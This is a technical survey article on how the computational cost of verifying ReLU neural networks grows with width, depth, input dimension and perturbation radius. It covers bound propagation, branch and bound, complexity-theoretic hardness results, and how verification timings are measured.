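# How the Cost of Neural Network Verification Grows with Width, Depth, Input Dimension and Perturbation Radius

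## What does it mean to verify a neural network, and what makes up the cost?

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that a trained network behaves as required on every input in a given set. Testing checks only the inputs someone tried, which is weak assurance for networks that control machines and for image classifiers, whose output can change after an alteration too small for a person to notice. A verifier is a program that analyzes the whole set of inputs at once and returns a proof, an input that violates the requirement, or no answer.

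Verification times vary enormously. A standard test case, ACAS Xu, consists of 45 small networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft to help them avoid collisions. All 45 have the same layout of 300 neurons. Yet their original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). Size has a large effect, as later experiments show, but it cannot be the only factor.

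### Networks and queries

Most of the research concerns feedforward ReLU networks, which are chains of layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers it receives, adds a constant to each sum, and applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. In symbols close to those of Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, layer i computes

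z(i) = W(i) h(i−1) + b(i), and then h(i) = ReLU(z(i)),

where h(0) is the input, W(i) a matrix of learned weights and b(i) a list of learned constants. The last layer skips the ReLU and outputs its sums. Each entry of z(i) belongs to one neuron. The width of a layer is its number of neurons, the depth of the network is its number of layers, and the input dimension is the number of values in h(0). An ACAS Xu network has input dimension 5; a classifier for colour images of 32 by 32 pixels has input dimension 3,072.

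A neuron is on when its sum is positive and off otherwise. If we knew whether each neuron was on or off, the network would be a single linear function, whose lowest value is easy to find. The difficulty comes from the number of on/off patterns that the allowed inputs can produce.

A verification query consists of a network, a set of allowed inputs and a property that the outputs must have. The most common property is local robustness, which requires the predicted class of a correctly classified image to stay the same under any change of at most ε to each pixel value. Here ε is the perturbation radius, and the allowed inputs form a box around the original image. Some queries let only part of the input vary. The effective input dimension is the number of coordinates that can change. If only a patch of 5 by 5 pixels in a grey image may change, the effective input dimension is 25, whatever the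 size of the image.

A classifier gives each class a score and picks the highest. The margin is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes, and the query holds if the margin stays positive over the whole box. Checking the query therefore becomes a problem of minimising the margin instead of a question of logic. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) shows that the same method works for any property that combines linear inequalities with AND and OR. Adding a few layers gives the network a single output, and the property holds if the minimum of that output is positive.

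As ε grows, the box grows and the worst-case margin cannot rise. The critical radius is the smallest radius at which a violating input exists. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues estimate it with a form of binary search, in which they query a verifier at different radii and narrow the interval after each answer. They define the critical radius as the largest radius that is still safe, but in theory the difference between the two definitions is negligible. If the verifier times out on some queries, the interval stays wide.

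### Bounds and splits

*Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* (König, Bosman and colleagues, 2024) divides verifiers into complete and incomplete. A complete verifier always reaches a yes or no answer if given unlimited time. An incomplete verifier is faster and its proofs are valid, but it may fail to prove a true property. It typically computes a lower bound on the worst-case margin. A positive bound proves the property, but a negative one leaves the query undecided, because the true worst-case margin lies above the bound and could have either sign. The distance between the bound and the true worst-case margin is called the relaxation gap.

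The usual way to get such a limit is bound propagation. The verifier starts from the ranges of the inputs, computes a guaranteed lower limit l and upper limit u for every neuron's sum in the first layer, uses those to compute limits for the second layer, and so on to the output. If l is at least 0, the neuron is on for every allowed input and passes its sum along. If u is at most 0, the neuron is off for every allowed input and outputs 0. If l is below 0 and u is above 0, the neuron is called unstable, because the limits leave open the possibility that it is on for some allowed inputs and off for others. Loose limits can make a neuron unstable even if it is actually on for all allowed inputs or off for all of them.

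Unstable neurons are where a bound loses accuracy. The crudest treatment, interval arithmetic, records only that the output lies between 0 and u. A better one encloses the bent graph of the ReLU in a triangle. The output must be at least 0, at least z, and at most

u(z − l) / (u − l),

which is the straight line from the point (l, 0) to the point (u, u). CROWN, the method on which Wang and colleagues build, keeps this upper line and replaces the two lower edges by a single line αz, with a slope α between 0 and 1. That small sacrifice lets a verifier push linear bounds through the network on a graphics processor (GPU), without calling a solver for linear programs.

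If the bound is too loose to prove the property, a complete verifier can use branch and bound, which cuts the query into pieces. The verifier splits an unsettled subproblem, computes a new bound for each piece, discards every piece whose bound is positive, and repeats until no pieces remain or one yields a violating input. It can split the range of an input coordinate, or it can split on a neuron, treating the "on" and "off" cases separately. The neuron is linear in each case, so its triangle disappears along with the error it caused. Once the verifier has split every unstable neuron, only linear problems remain, which makes the method complete. It can also be slow, because k unstable neurons allow up to 2^k combinations. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes linear bounds combined with branch and bound as the state of the art, with many subproblems processed in parallel on a GPU.

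### A worked example

Our example network has two inputs, x1 and x2, each in the range [−ε, ε]. It has two hidden neurons, h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), and its margin is 1 − h1 − h2. The network is small enough to solve by hand, so we can compare each method's result with the exact answer.

The margin is lowest where h1 + h2 is highest. If both neurons are on, x2 cancels and the sum is 2·x1, which is at most 2ε. If only one is on, the sum is x1 + x2 or x1 − x2, which is also at most 2ε. The true worst-case margin is therefore 1 − 2ε, and the critical radius is 0.5.

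Interval arithmetic does much worse. Both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 lie in [−2ε, 2ε], so each neuron outputs at most 2ε, and the margin is at least 1 − 4ε. This proves the property only for ε below 0.25. The bound is loose because it allows both neurons to reach 2ε together, which would require x2 to equal ε and −ε at the same time.

The triangle relaxation repairs that mistake. With l = −2ε and u = 2ε, the upper line is z/2 + ε, so

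h1 + h2 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + ε + (x1 − x2)/2 + ε = x1 + 2ε ≤ 3ε.

Now x2 cancels. The margin is at least 1 − 3ε, so the proof succeeds for ε below 1/3. The remaining relaxation gap of ε comes from the triangles. At x1 = ε and x2 = 0, each neuron outputs ε, but the upper line allows 1.5ε.

Suppose that ε = 0.4. The true worst-case margin is 0.2, so the property holds, but the linear bound is −0.2 and the verifier has to split. Suppose it splits on h1 first. In the "off" case, h1 is 0 and h2 is at most 2ε, so the margin is at least 0.2, which proves this case. In the "on" case, h1 equals x1 + x2, but h2 still has its triangle relaxation. The relaxed sum still reaches 3ε, at x1 = x2 = ε, so the bound is still −0.2 and the verifier must split on h2 as well. With both neurons on, the sum is 2·x1; with h2 off, it is x1 + x2. Neither exceeds 2ε, so the margin is at least 0.2 in both cases. The completed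 proof has three final subproblems and required five bounds, one for the original query and two after each split. The same tree works for every radius from 1/3 up to 0.5.

| Radius ε | What settles the query | Work |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.25 | interval bounds | one bound |
| 0.25 to just below 1/3 | linear bounds | one bound |
| 1/3 to just below 0.5 | linear bounds and two neuron splits | five bounds, three final subproblems |
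| 0.5 and above | a violating input, such as (ε, 0) | one evaluation of the network, once the input is known |

The count of three is specific to splitting on neurons. Halving the range of x1 instead gives two subproblems and a bound of 1 − 8ε/3, which is enough up to a radius of 0.375 but fails at 0.4. Splitting on neurons would not have been enough for interval arithmetic, which still gives 1 − 4ε when both neurons are on. Some queries need no splitting even when the property is close to being false. Bunel and colleagues explain the same methods on a toy network whose two hidden neurons are never on together, and the linear relaxation proves that network's property without splitting.

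### Two factors

The example suggests a simple account of where the time goes:

total cost = cost of one bound × number of subproblems.

"Cost of one bound" here means the average time per subproblem, including the time spent choosing where to split. On a GPU, which processes subproblems in batches, this is the time for a batch divided by the number of subproblems in it. The formula leaves out start-up time and the time many verifiers first spend searching for violating inputs. Counting all the subproblems or only the final ones makes little difference, because splitting in two each time makes the total almost exactly twice the number of final ones.

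Changing a query can affect the computation per bound, the number of subproblems, or both. In the two-neuron network, computing a linear bound takes the same arithmetic at ε = 0.1 as at ε = 0.4, but verification needs one bound at the smaller radius and five at the larger. Adding neurons makes each bound take more computation and may also make the bounds looser, which raises the number of subproblems.

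Verifiers trade time per subproblem against the number of subproblems, so neither is informative alone. On ACAS Xu, Bunel and colleagues compared their own verifier, BaBSB, with several older ones. Reluplex, the best of the older verifiers, took 0.30 seconds per subproblem and solved 79% of 188 queries in two hours. BaBSB took 1.81 seconds per subproblem but solved 98% within one hour. It had far fewer subproblems to solve because it computed tighter bounds and chose its splits better.

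*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) uses the information from each split to tighten the limits on neurons throughout the network. On a set of control-system queries named lsnc, its most thorough variant cut the number of subproblems from 142 million to 5.3 million. The total time fell only from 115 to 84 seconds, because each remaining subproblem took about 20 times as long. On another set, nn4sys, the same variant needed fewer subproblems than a less thorough one (2.14 million against 2.69 million) but took more than twice as long (2,846 seconds against 1,194).

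### Measuring the cost

Running time is the obvious measure, but it depends on the machine, the software and the time limit the experimenter sets. Some limit is unavoidable. *SATzilla* (2011), a paper on solvers for a related family of hard problems in Boolean logic, notes that one run can take weeks while another on an instance of the same size takes milliseconds. In neural network verification the limits vary widely. VNN-COMP, the yearly competition that Kaulen and colleagues report on, allowed 116 seconds per ACAS Xu query in 2025. König and colleagues allowed an hour, Bunel and colleagues up to two hours, and Zhou and colleagues three days for some very hard control problems. A timeout rate is the share of queries still undecided when the limit runs out, so it is hard to interpret unless the limit is reported with it.

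An undecided query has not always timed out. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) examined when a group of verifiers gave up under a 900-second limit. More than half of the inconclusive verdicts came near the limit, but almost a third came within the first seconds because many of the tools rejected the problem. These early failures reflect missing software support rather than the growth of the search.

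The number of subproblems is less sensitive to hardware, which makes it attractive for studying growth. But a time limit also cuts this count short. *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices* (2019) gives no average branch length for runs that hit its three-hour limit, because their search trees were incomplete.

Many papers show their results as a cactus plot, which plots the times of the solved queries from shortest to longest and leaves out the queries that timed out. The curve climbs slowly through the easy queries, then steeply, and stops at the number solved. Some authors plot the running total of the times instead, and Bunel and colleagues swap the axes to show the share of queries solved within each time budget. All these versions reflect failures, since a verifier that solves fewer queries has a shorter curve. They do not show whether two verifiers solved the same queries,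 and König and colleagues found that the best verifiers often solve different ones.

An average can hide much more of the growth in cost when some queries time out. Suppose five queries on a small network take 1 second each and five take 50 seconds, for an average of 25.5 seconds. On a larger network, every query takes ten times as long, so the true average is 255 seconds. If the time limit is 100 seconds, the five harder queries time out. An experimenter who drops them reports an average of 10 seconds, and the larger network looks faster to verify than the small one. An experimenter who counts them at the limit reports 55 seconds, and a tenfold increase looks like a doubling. The PAR-2 score, used to rank Boolean solvers in *SAT Competition 2020* (Froleyks, Heule and colleagues, 2021), counts each unsolved instance at twice the limit. Here it gives 105 seconds, which is closer but still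 far too low. The penalty was chosen for ranking solvers and does not depend on how long the unfinished runs would have taken.

Published tables contain both distortions. Zhou and colleagues average only over the queries that each verifier proved. On oval22, a set of 30 image queries, one version of their verifier proves 27 and averages 46 seconds, while the older β-CROWN proves 20 and averages 29. The stronger verifier looks slower, most likely because its average includes hard queries on which the other one failed. König and colleagues count timeouts at the limit of 3,600 seconds, but they average only over queries that at least one verifier solved. For ReLU networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the verifier Neurify averages 235 seconds over 972 of the 2,500 queries. Counting the other 1,528 at the limit would raise the average to about 2,290 seconds, and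 even this is an underestimate because those runs were stopped before they finished. Leaving them out is reasonable for comparing verifiers on solvable queries, which was the study's aim, but would be badly misleading for judging how verification time grows.

Statisticians call a run right-censored when it is stopped at a time limit and all they know about its true length is that it is at least that limit. *Too much information* (2022), another study of Boolean solvers, handles such runs with the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which comes from medical survival statistics and uses unfinished runs without assigning them a finishing time. When every run has the same limit, the estimate is the share of queries still unsolved at each moment up to the limit. The median time is also reliable as long as fewer than half of the queries time out. Leaving out undecided queries does little harm when they are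 rare and the paper reports how rare. For example, *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) excludes them from its robustness statistics and puts them at 1% to 5% in its main experiments.

A timeout rate, even a carefully measured one, applies only to the queries it was measured on. To make the CIFAR-100 set in the 2025 competition harder, the proposers removed every image that plain CROWN could verify. The failure rate on the remaining images is therefore much higher than it would be on images drawn at random.

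## How fast can the cost grow in the worst case?

Complexity theory studies how the number of steps must grow on the hardest queries of each size, regardless of machine, software or time limit. For exact verification, which is what a complete verifier does, the simplest methods take time exponential in the number of neurons or in the input dimension. There is strong evidence that no exact method can avoid exponential growth altogether.

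### Two brute-force methods

One method tries every on/off pattern of the unstable neurons. The inputs that produce a given pattern satisfy a set of linear inequalities, so solving a linear program either finds the lowest margin among them or shows that no input produces the pattern. There are at most 2^k patterns for k unstable neurons, which means up to about a million linear programs when k is 20 and 1.3 × 10^30 when k is 100. Each linear program takes polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Sälzer and Lange (2022) point out in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* that verification therefore takes polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed limit, however many inputs the network has.

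The other method skips the patterns that no input can produce. In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron switches between on and off where its weighted sum is zero. With two inputs this boundary is a line, with three a plane, and with more a hyperplane. Together the boundaries cut the input space into regions, and the network is linear inside each region. With n neurons and d inputs, the number of regions is at most

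C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d),

where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of n. The case of two inputs shows why. A new line crosses each of the j lines already there at most once, so the crossings divide it into at most j + 1 pieces, and each piece cuts one region in two. Starting from one region and adding n lines gives at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 regions, which is the formula for d = 2. The two-neuron network of the earlier example has 1 + 2 + 1 = 4.

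| Inputs d | Most regions with 100 neurons | Most regions with 200 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,051 | 20,101 |
| 5 | 79,375,496 | 2,601,668,491 |
| 100 | 2^100, about 1.3 × 10^30 | about 8.5 × 10^59 |

When the number of neurons n is much larger than the number of inputs d, the count is close to n^d/d!. Doubling the neurons then multiplies the count by about 4 with two inputs and by about 33 with five. The count reaches 2^n only when there are at least as many inputs as neurons.

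Each extra layer divides the regions again. Inside one region of the first layer, the sums of the second-layer neurons are linear functions of the input, so their boundaries can divide that region into as many pieces as the formula allows. A network with L hidden layers of n neurons can therefore have on the order of n^(Ld) regions. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that lists them all. Layer by layer, it splits every region along the boundaries of the next layer, discards empty pieces, and records the linear function that applies in each remaining region. It then solves linear programs in each final region. The total time is n^(Ld) multiplied by a polynomial in N, the number of bits needed to write down the query.

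The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. Applying the formula layer by layer allows up to 1.8 × 10^38 regions, compared with 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, on/off patterns. The region count is 52 orders of magnitude smaller because there are only five inputs, but it is still too many to check one by one.

### Verification is hard even for one hidden layer

A yes/no problem belongs to the class NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. Deciding whether a query has a violating input is in NP because the violating input itself is the proof. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. No polynomial-time algorithm solves an NP-hard problem unless P = NP, which most researchers doubt. Verification is the opposite problem of deciding whether the property holds,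 so the yes and no answers are swapped and the corresponding term is coNP-hard. An exact algorithm for either problem also solves the other.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proves that finding a violating input is NP-complete. The proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that every three-term clause in a list has at least one true term. It turns each 3-SAT problem into a network with an input for each variable and a small group of neurons for each clause. The network's output reaches a target value only if all the clauses are true.

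Sälzer and Lange found and repaired two gaps in this proof. The proof assumed without justification that a violating input never needs too many digits to write down. It also relied on a few neurons to force each input close to 0 or 1, but those neurons allow every value in between. Sälzer and Lange replaced them with neurons that compute |x − 1/2| − 1/2, which is zero only at 0 and 1. They then strengthened the theorem by showing that finding a violating input is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer, one output and a box of allowed inputs. In deeper networks, the same is true even if every weight and constant takes one of three values (zero, a fixed positive number or a fixed negative number), so rounding the weights to a few values does not remove the worst case.

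In *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) describe the case of one hidden layer and one output as open, although Sälzer and Lange had already settled it for boxes. The 2024 theorem is more general, showing that verification is coNP-hard for any set of allowed inputs that contains a ball, however small. The older proof relies on the box because its corners represent the true/false choices. In the newer proof, the boundary of every hidden neuron passes through the centre of the ball, so all of these neurons remain unstable however small the ball is. A small perturbation radius therefore doesn't rule out hard cases, although it often makes a given network easier to verify.

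### Where the hardness comes from

The proof by Froese, Grillo and Skutella starts from a graph problem called Positive Cut, which is NP-complete. Each edge of a graph has a whole-number weight, which may be negative, and the question is whether we can divide the nodes into two groups so that the edges between the groups have a positive total weight.

The matching network has one input for each node. For an edge of weight w between nodes i and j, two hidden neurons compute

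ReLU(xi − xj) + ReLU(xj − xi) = |xi − xj|,

and the output adds w times this amount. Now set the inputs in one group to 1 and those in the other to 0. An edge inside a group contributes nothing, and an edge between the groups contributes its weight. The output is the total weight of the cut, so a positive cut gives an input with a positive output.

Conversely, if no cut has positive weight, no input gives a positive output. If the input values are placed on a number line and a marker slides from the lowest to the highest, the marker divides the nodes into two groups at each position, and |xi − xj| is the distance over which it separates i from j. The output is therefore a sum of cut weights, each multiplied by the distance over which that cut applies, so it can be positive only if at least one cut weight is positive.

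For a triangle with weights 3, −2 and −2, the output is

3|x1 − x2| − 2|x1 − x3| − 2|x2 − x3|.

The input (1, 0, 0) gives 1, so the property "the output is never positive" is false. If we change both −2s to −4, the three possible cuts have weights −1, −1 and −8, and the property is true. With 50 nodes there are about 5.6 × 10^14 cuts. Each neuron only compares two inputs, but a proof has to rule out every cut. A polynomial-time verifier could do this for every graph in polynomial time, which is impossible unless P = NP.

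### Few inputs help only up to a point

The cut network has one input for every node, so its hard cases have many inputs. Enumerating regions takes much less time when there are few inputs, and the time is polynomial for any fixed d, but d is in the exponent. A better algorithm might take time ρ(d)·N^c, where ρ depends only on d and the power c is the same for every d. A problem that has such an algorithm is called fixed-parameter tractable. With n = 1,000 and d = 10, for example, n^d is 10^30, while 2^d·n^3 is about 10^12. There was some reason to hope for such an algorithm, because Froese, Grillo and Skutella had found one for the related problem of deciding whether two different inputs to a ReLU layer can give the same output.

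Froese and colleagues showed that verification has no such algorithm, under a standard assumption. Their theorem concerns networks with d inputs, one hidden layer, one output and no added constants, and the question is whether any input gives a positive output. If the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, no algorithm answers this question for all such networks in time

ρ(d)·N^o(d),

whatever the function ρ. Here o(d) stands for any exponent that grows more slowly than d, such as the square root of d. The hypothesis states that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with v variables in time 2^o(v). It is unproved, and it assumes more than P ≠ NP. The same theorem shows that the problem is W[1]-hard with respect to d, which rules out fixed-parameter tractability under a somewhat weaker assumption. The result also applies to small boxes. Without added constants, halving the input halves the output, so a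 positive output anywhere implies one in every box around zero.

The proof uses each input to encode a choice among many options. It starts from the problem of choosing one node of each colour, in a graph with k colours, so that all the chosen nodes are joined to one another. The network has one input per colour, and every node has a whole number as its code. Three neurons make a narrow spike that adds 1 to the output when an input equals the code of a node of that input's colour. Further spikes add 1 when the sum of two inputs equals the sum of the codes of two joined nodes. The codes come from a list such as 1, 2, 4, 8, 13, in which every pair has a different sum, so the sum identifies the pair. For three colours, the maximum output is 6 if the wanted nodes exist and at most 5 otherwise. One extra input then replaces the added constants. Each input in the cut network encoded a choice between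 two groups, but here it encodes a choice among all the nodes of a colour, so the number of combinations that k inputs can encode grows like n^k.

Enumeration is "essentially optimal" in the sense that its exponent for one hidden layer is d and, by the theorem, the exponent of any exact algorithm must grow in proportion to d. Froese and colleagues leave open whether an algorithm could run in time n^(cd) with c below 1. For 100 neurons and 10 inputs, c = 1/2 would mean 10^10 steps instead of 10^20. The theorem also describes growth across all networks, so it sets no minimum time for any particular one, such as an ACAS Xu network.

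The same worst-case limit applies even to estimating the highest output over a box to within any constant factor. Froese and colleagues also prove that the problem is NP-hard with a single input if the number of layers is unlimited, because the early layers can extract the digits of that input, and each digit then acts as a separate choice.

### Typical networks have far fewer regions

Hard cases need carefully arranged weights. For example, two neurons can fold the interval from 0 to 1 in half and stretch it back to full length. Ten such layers cut the interval into 1,024 regions with only 20 neurons, while a single hidden layer of 20 neurons could make at most 21. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, asked whether ordinary deep networks come close to the maximum number of regions.

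For networks with random weights and constants, they proved an upper bound on the average number of regions per unit volume in a sufficiently large cube of inputs. With m neurons in total and d inputs, where m is at least d, the bound is

(T·m)^d / d!.

The factor T depends on how steeply the neurons' sums change with the input and on how tightly the random constants cluster. Depth enters only through T, which stays bounded in wide networks at the start of training. Along a straight line through the input space, a new region begins wherever a neuron switches on or off. A very large number of regions would therefore require the sums of typical neurons to cross zero many times, which rarely happens with random weights.

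Training could in principle make T grow, so this part of the argument relies on experiments. Hanin and Rolnick trained fully connected networks on MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits, and counted regions on flat two-dimensional slices of the input space. For a network of m neurons, the count began near m²/2, dipped slightly and recovered, and never grew exponentially. They then tried to raise the count by training a network with three layers of 32 neurons to memorise random labels for random points in the plane. The predicted count for these 96 neurons is 96²/2 = 4,608 regions. Memorising more points raised the count, but only by a small constant factor.

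These networks were small, and the counts covered only lines and planes. Larger counts are difficult to obtain because exact counting is NP-hard even with one hidden layer, as Stargalla and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*. Hanin and Rolnick's theorem also leaves out networks that reuse the same weights in several places, as convolutional image classifiers do, although they expect similar results for such networks.

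For networks with few inputs, the finding greatly reduces the number of regions that depth is expected to add. If the ACAS Xu networks follow the m^d/d! pattern, each has about 300^5/120, or 20 billion, regions instead of the 10^38 that the layer-by-layer formula allows. The finding helps very little for image classifiers, because with 5,000 neurons and the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, the same expression exceeds 10^900. If there are fewer neurons than inputs, the bound is again 2^m.

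Even an accurate region count would not predict a modern verifier's running time. At a millisecond per region, 20 billion regions would take almost eight months. Yet Bunel and colleagues' BaBSB settled almost all of its ACAS Xu queries within an hour, and at its average speed it can process only about 2,000 subproblems in that time. The difference arises because a query's box contains only some of the regions and because bounds can prove the property for many regions at once. Katz and colleagues saw a similar effect in Reluplex, whose deepest chain of neuron splits on these networks was always well below 300.

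The region count can also underestimate the cost. A verifier with loose bounds may split on neurons that never switch inside the box, and so spend time on patterns that no input produces. Even a network with few regions can therefore need a long search.

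## How does a single bound get costlier and looser as networks grow?

As networks grow, each bound takes longer to compute and is more often too loose to settle a subproblem. Methods that give tighter bounds take more time. We can compare the methods by counting the multiplications each one needs for a fully connected network with about w inputs and L hidden layers of w neurons each.

### Interval bounds cost about two forward passes

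A forward pass evaluates the network on a single input. Each layer multiplies a w × w matrix by a list of w numbers, which takes w² multiplications, so a pass through L layers takes Lw² multiplications.

Interval arithmetic replaces the single input with a box. If a box has centre c and half-widths r, the weighted sums of the next layer lie in a box with

centre Wc + b and half-widths |W|r,

where |W| is the weight matrix with its minus signs removed. Each layer therefore needs two matrix-by-list products instead of one, and the ReLU only has to act on the two ends of each interval. The total is 2Lw², or two forward passes. Besides the weights, the verifier stores just two numbers for each neuron of the current layer.

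Removing the minus signs also makes the bound loose. Suppose two layers have no ReLU between them. The true half-widths of the output are |W₂W₁|r, because contributions with opposite signs cancel when we multiply the matrices first. Interval arithmetic computes |W₂||W₁|r, where nothing cancels. A method that keeps the cancellation has to multiply one matrix by another, which takes w³ multiplications instead of the w² needed to multiply a matrix by a vector. That extra factor of w is the main reason tighter bounds take more computation.

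### Tracking the inputs costs up to L²w³

A zonotope describes each neuron's value as a centre plus a weighted sum of shared variables, each ranging from −1 to 1. The method starts with one variable per input. Because the neurons share these variables, opposite contributions cancel, as x2 did in the two-neuron example. At an unstable neuron, the method encloses the graph of the ReLU between two parallel lines and adds a new variable for the position between them.

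Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026) explain in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* that one linear layer of width w takes w²q multiplications with q variables. If nearly all neurons are unstable, q grows from w to about Lw across L layers, and the total is about L²w³/2. If few are unstable, q stays near w and the total is about Lw³.

CROWN and DeepPoly, which uses the same kind of bounds, work backward from the output. They start with the margin as a linear function of the last hidden layer and replace each unstable neuron by one of its two enclosing lines, the lower if the neuron's coefficient is positive and the upper if it is negative. Substituting the weighted sums gives a linear function of the layer before, and repeating these steps gives a linear function of the inputs. The minimum of this last function over the box is its value at the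 centre minus ε times the sum of the absolute coefficients.

For a single output, this backward pass carries one list of w coefficients through L layers and takes about Lw² multiplications, the same as a forward pass. Most of the computation goes into finding the lower and upper limits of every hidden neuron, which are needed to draw the enclosing lines. The verifier gets these limits by running the same procedure from each neuron. For the w neurons of layer i, it carries w lists of coefficients back through i − 1 layers, which takes (i − 1)w³ multiplications. Adding up the layers gives L(L − 1)w³/2, and computing upper as well as lower limits doubles this to roughly L²w³. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) explain the quadratic dependence on L in the same way in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*.

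With 10 layers of 1,000 neurons, interval bounds take 20 million multiplications and backward bounds take 90 billion. Doubling the width multiplies the interval count by 4 and the backward count by 8, while doubling the depth multiplies them by 2 and about 4. A verifier can avoid most of the backward multiplications by using interval arithmetic to bound the hidden neurons and running the backward pass only from the output, but the enclosing lines are then further from the ReLU. Convolutional layers also take fewer multiplications than these formulas give, because each neuron depends on only a small patch of the previous layer.

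Timings by Fingerhut and colleagues match the predicted effect of depth. Doubling the depth from four layers to eight made interval bounds take 1.9 times as long (2.35 milliseconds instead of 1.21), CROWN 3.9 times as long (53.8 instead of 13.7) and zonotopes 4.1 times as long. The variant α-CROWN, which repeats the backward pass many times to tune the slopes of the lower lines, took 4.0 times as long with the added layers. It was also about 80 times slower than CROWN. These networks had only 32 neurons per hidden layer in each of two parallel halves, so the timings do not test the w³ term. Software overhead is also large at this size. Interval propagation in a standard toolbox took about ten times as long as two plain forward passes that give the same answer on these networks.

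### Linear and semidefinite programs

CROWN uses only one lower line per neuron, whereas a linear program keeps the whole triangle and finds the lowest margin that all the triangles together allow. The program has a variable for every neuron and a coefficient for every connection, so storing it takes about Lw² numbers. Finding the tightest limits for the hidden neurons requires solving two such programs per neuron, or up to 2Lw in all.

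How the time for one program grows is an empirical matter, and Bunel and colleagues give figures for two convolutional MNIST networks with the same layout. A linear program takes 0.17 seconds on the network with 1,226 ReLUs and more than 2 seconds on the one with 4,804. If time grows as a power p of the number of neurons, then

p = ln(2 / 0.17) / ln(4,804 / 1,226) ≈ 2.47 / 1.37 ≈ 1.8.

Elsewhere, the same paper reports more than 5 seconds per program for the larger network, which gives p ≈ 2.5. Both times are minimums, so the exponents are too. The exponent also depends on how we measure size. Based on the layer sizes in the paper, the larger network has about ten times as many connections as the smaller one. If we measure size by connections, the same times give an exponent between about 1.0 and 1.4.

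Two measurements are too few to support Bunel and colleagues' description of the growth as exponential, because an exponential curve and a power law can both fit them exactly. Another fourfold increase in neurons would raise the time per program from 2 seconds to about 24 seconds under the power law, or to more than 11 hours under the exponential. A third measurement would show which curve fits better. The power law is more plausible in theory, because algorithms exist that solve any linear program in polynomial time.

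Even power-law growth in solving time seriously slows branch and bound. In an hour, a verifier can solve about 21,000 programs at 0.17 seconds each but only 1,800 at 2 seconds. Recomputing every neuron's limits takes even longer. The smaller network has 442 neurons beyond the first layer, so solving two programs for each would take up to two and a half minutes per subproblem. One version of Bunel and colleagues' verifier did this and solved none of the easy MNIST queries within 100 seconds.

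Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, avoid the linear-program solver by replacing each equation that links one layer to the next with a penalty for violating it. Any choice of penalties gives a valid bound, and improving the penalties step by step tightens it. Each step takes only about as much arithmetic as a forward and a backward pass, and the verifier can stop at any time with a valid bound. For ReLU networks, the best penalties give the same bound as the linear program, so the method saves time without tightening the final bound.

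Semidefinite programs give a different answer because they add a variable for the product of each pair of neurons, which lets them represent the fact that two neurons cannot both be large. For n neurons in one group, the matrix has n² entries and the running time grows roughly as n³. Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, put the practical limit at about 10,000 neurons, even with the best solvers and hardware acceleration. With cubic growth, 65,000 neurons would take about 275 times as long as 10,000.

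| Method | Time | Memory beyond the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 2Lw² | 2w |
| Zonotopes | up to about L²w³/2 | up to about Lw² |
| Backward linear bounds for every neuron | about L²w³ | about 2w² |
| Linear programs for every neuron | up to 2Lw programs | about Lw² per program |
| Semidefinite program | about n³ for n neurons in a group | n² |

### Why looseness compounds

An unstable neuron adds an error that depends on its computed limits, l and u. The vertical gap in its triangle is widest at z = 0, where it equals −lu/(u − l). This gap is 0.5 for limits of −1 and 1, and 1 for limits of −2 and 2. If a neuron's sum truly lies between 1 and 5 but the computed limits are −1 and 7, the gap is 0.875 instead of zero. That error widens the limits in the next layer, which makes more neurons unstable and their triangles larger.

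Bunel and colleagues saw the effect when they shrank a query's input box in stages. Recomputing every neuron's limits at each stage gave a much tighter bound than shrinking only the inputs and keeping the old limits, and the difference was larger on a deep ACAS Xu network than on a shallow one.

For interval bounds, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, worked out the growth exactly in a simplified case. They studied networks with no ReLUs and with random weights drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. Their measure, τ, is the average width of the smallest box that contains the outputs divided by the average width of the box that interval arithmetic computes. A value of 1 means that the interval bounds are exact. For two layers with w neurons between them,

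τ(w) = √π · Γ((w + 1)/2) / (w · Γ(w/2)) ≈ √(π / 2w),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The square root comes from cancellation. Each entry of W₂W₁ is a sum of w terms with random signs, and the typical size of such a sum grows like √w. Interval arithmetic adds the absolute values of the same terms, and that total grows like w. With 500 neurons, τ is 0.056, so the intervals are about 18 times too wide.

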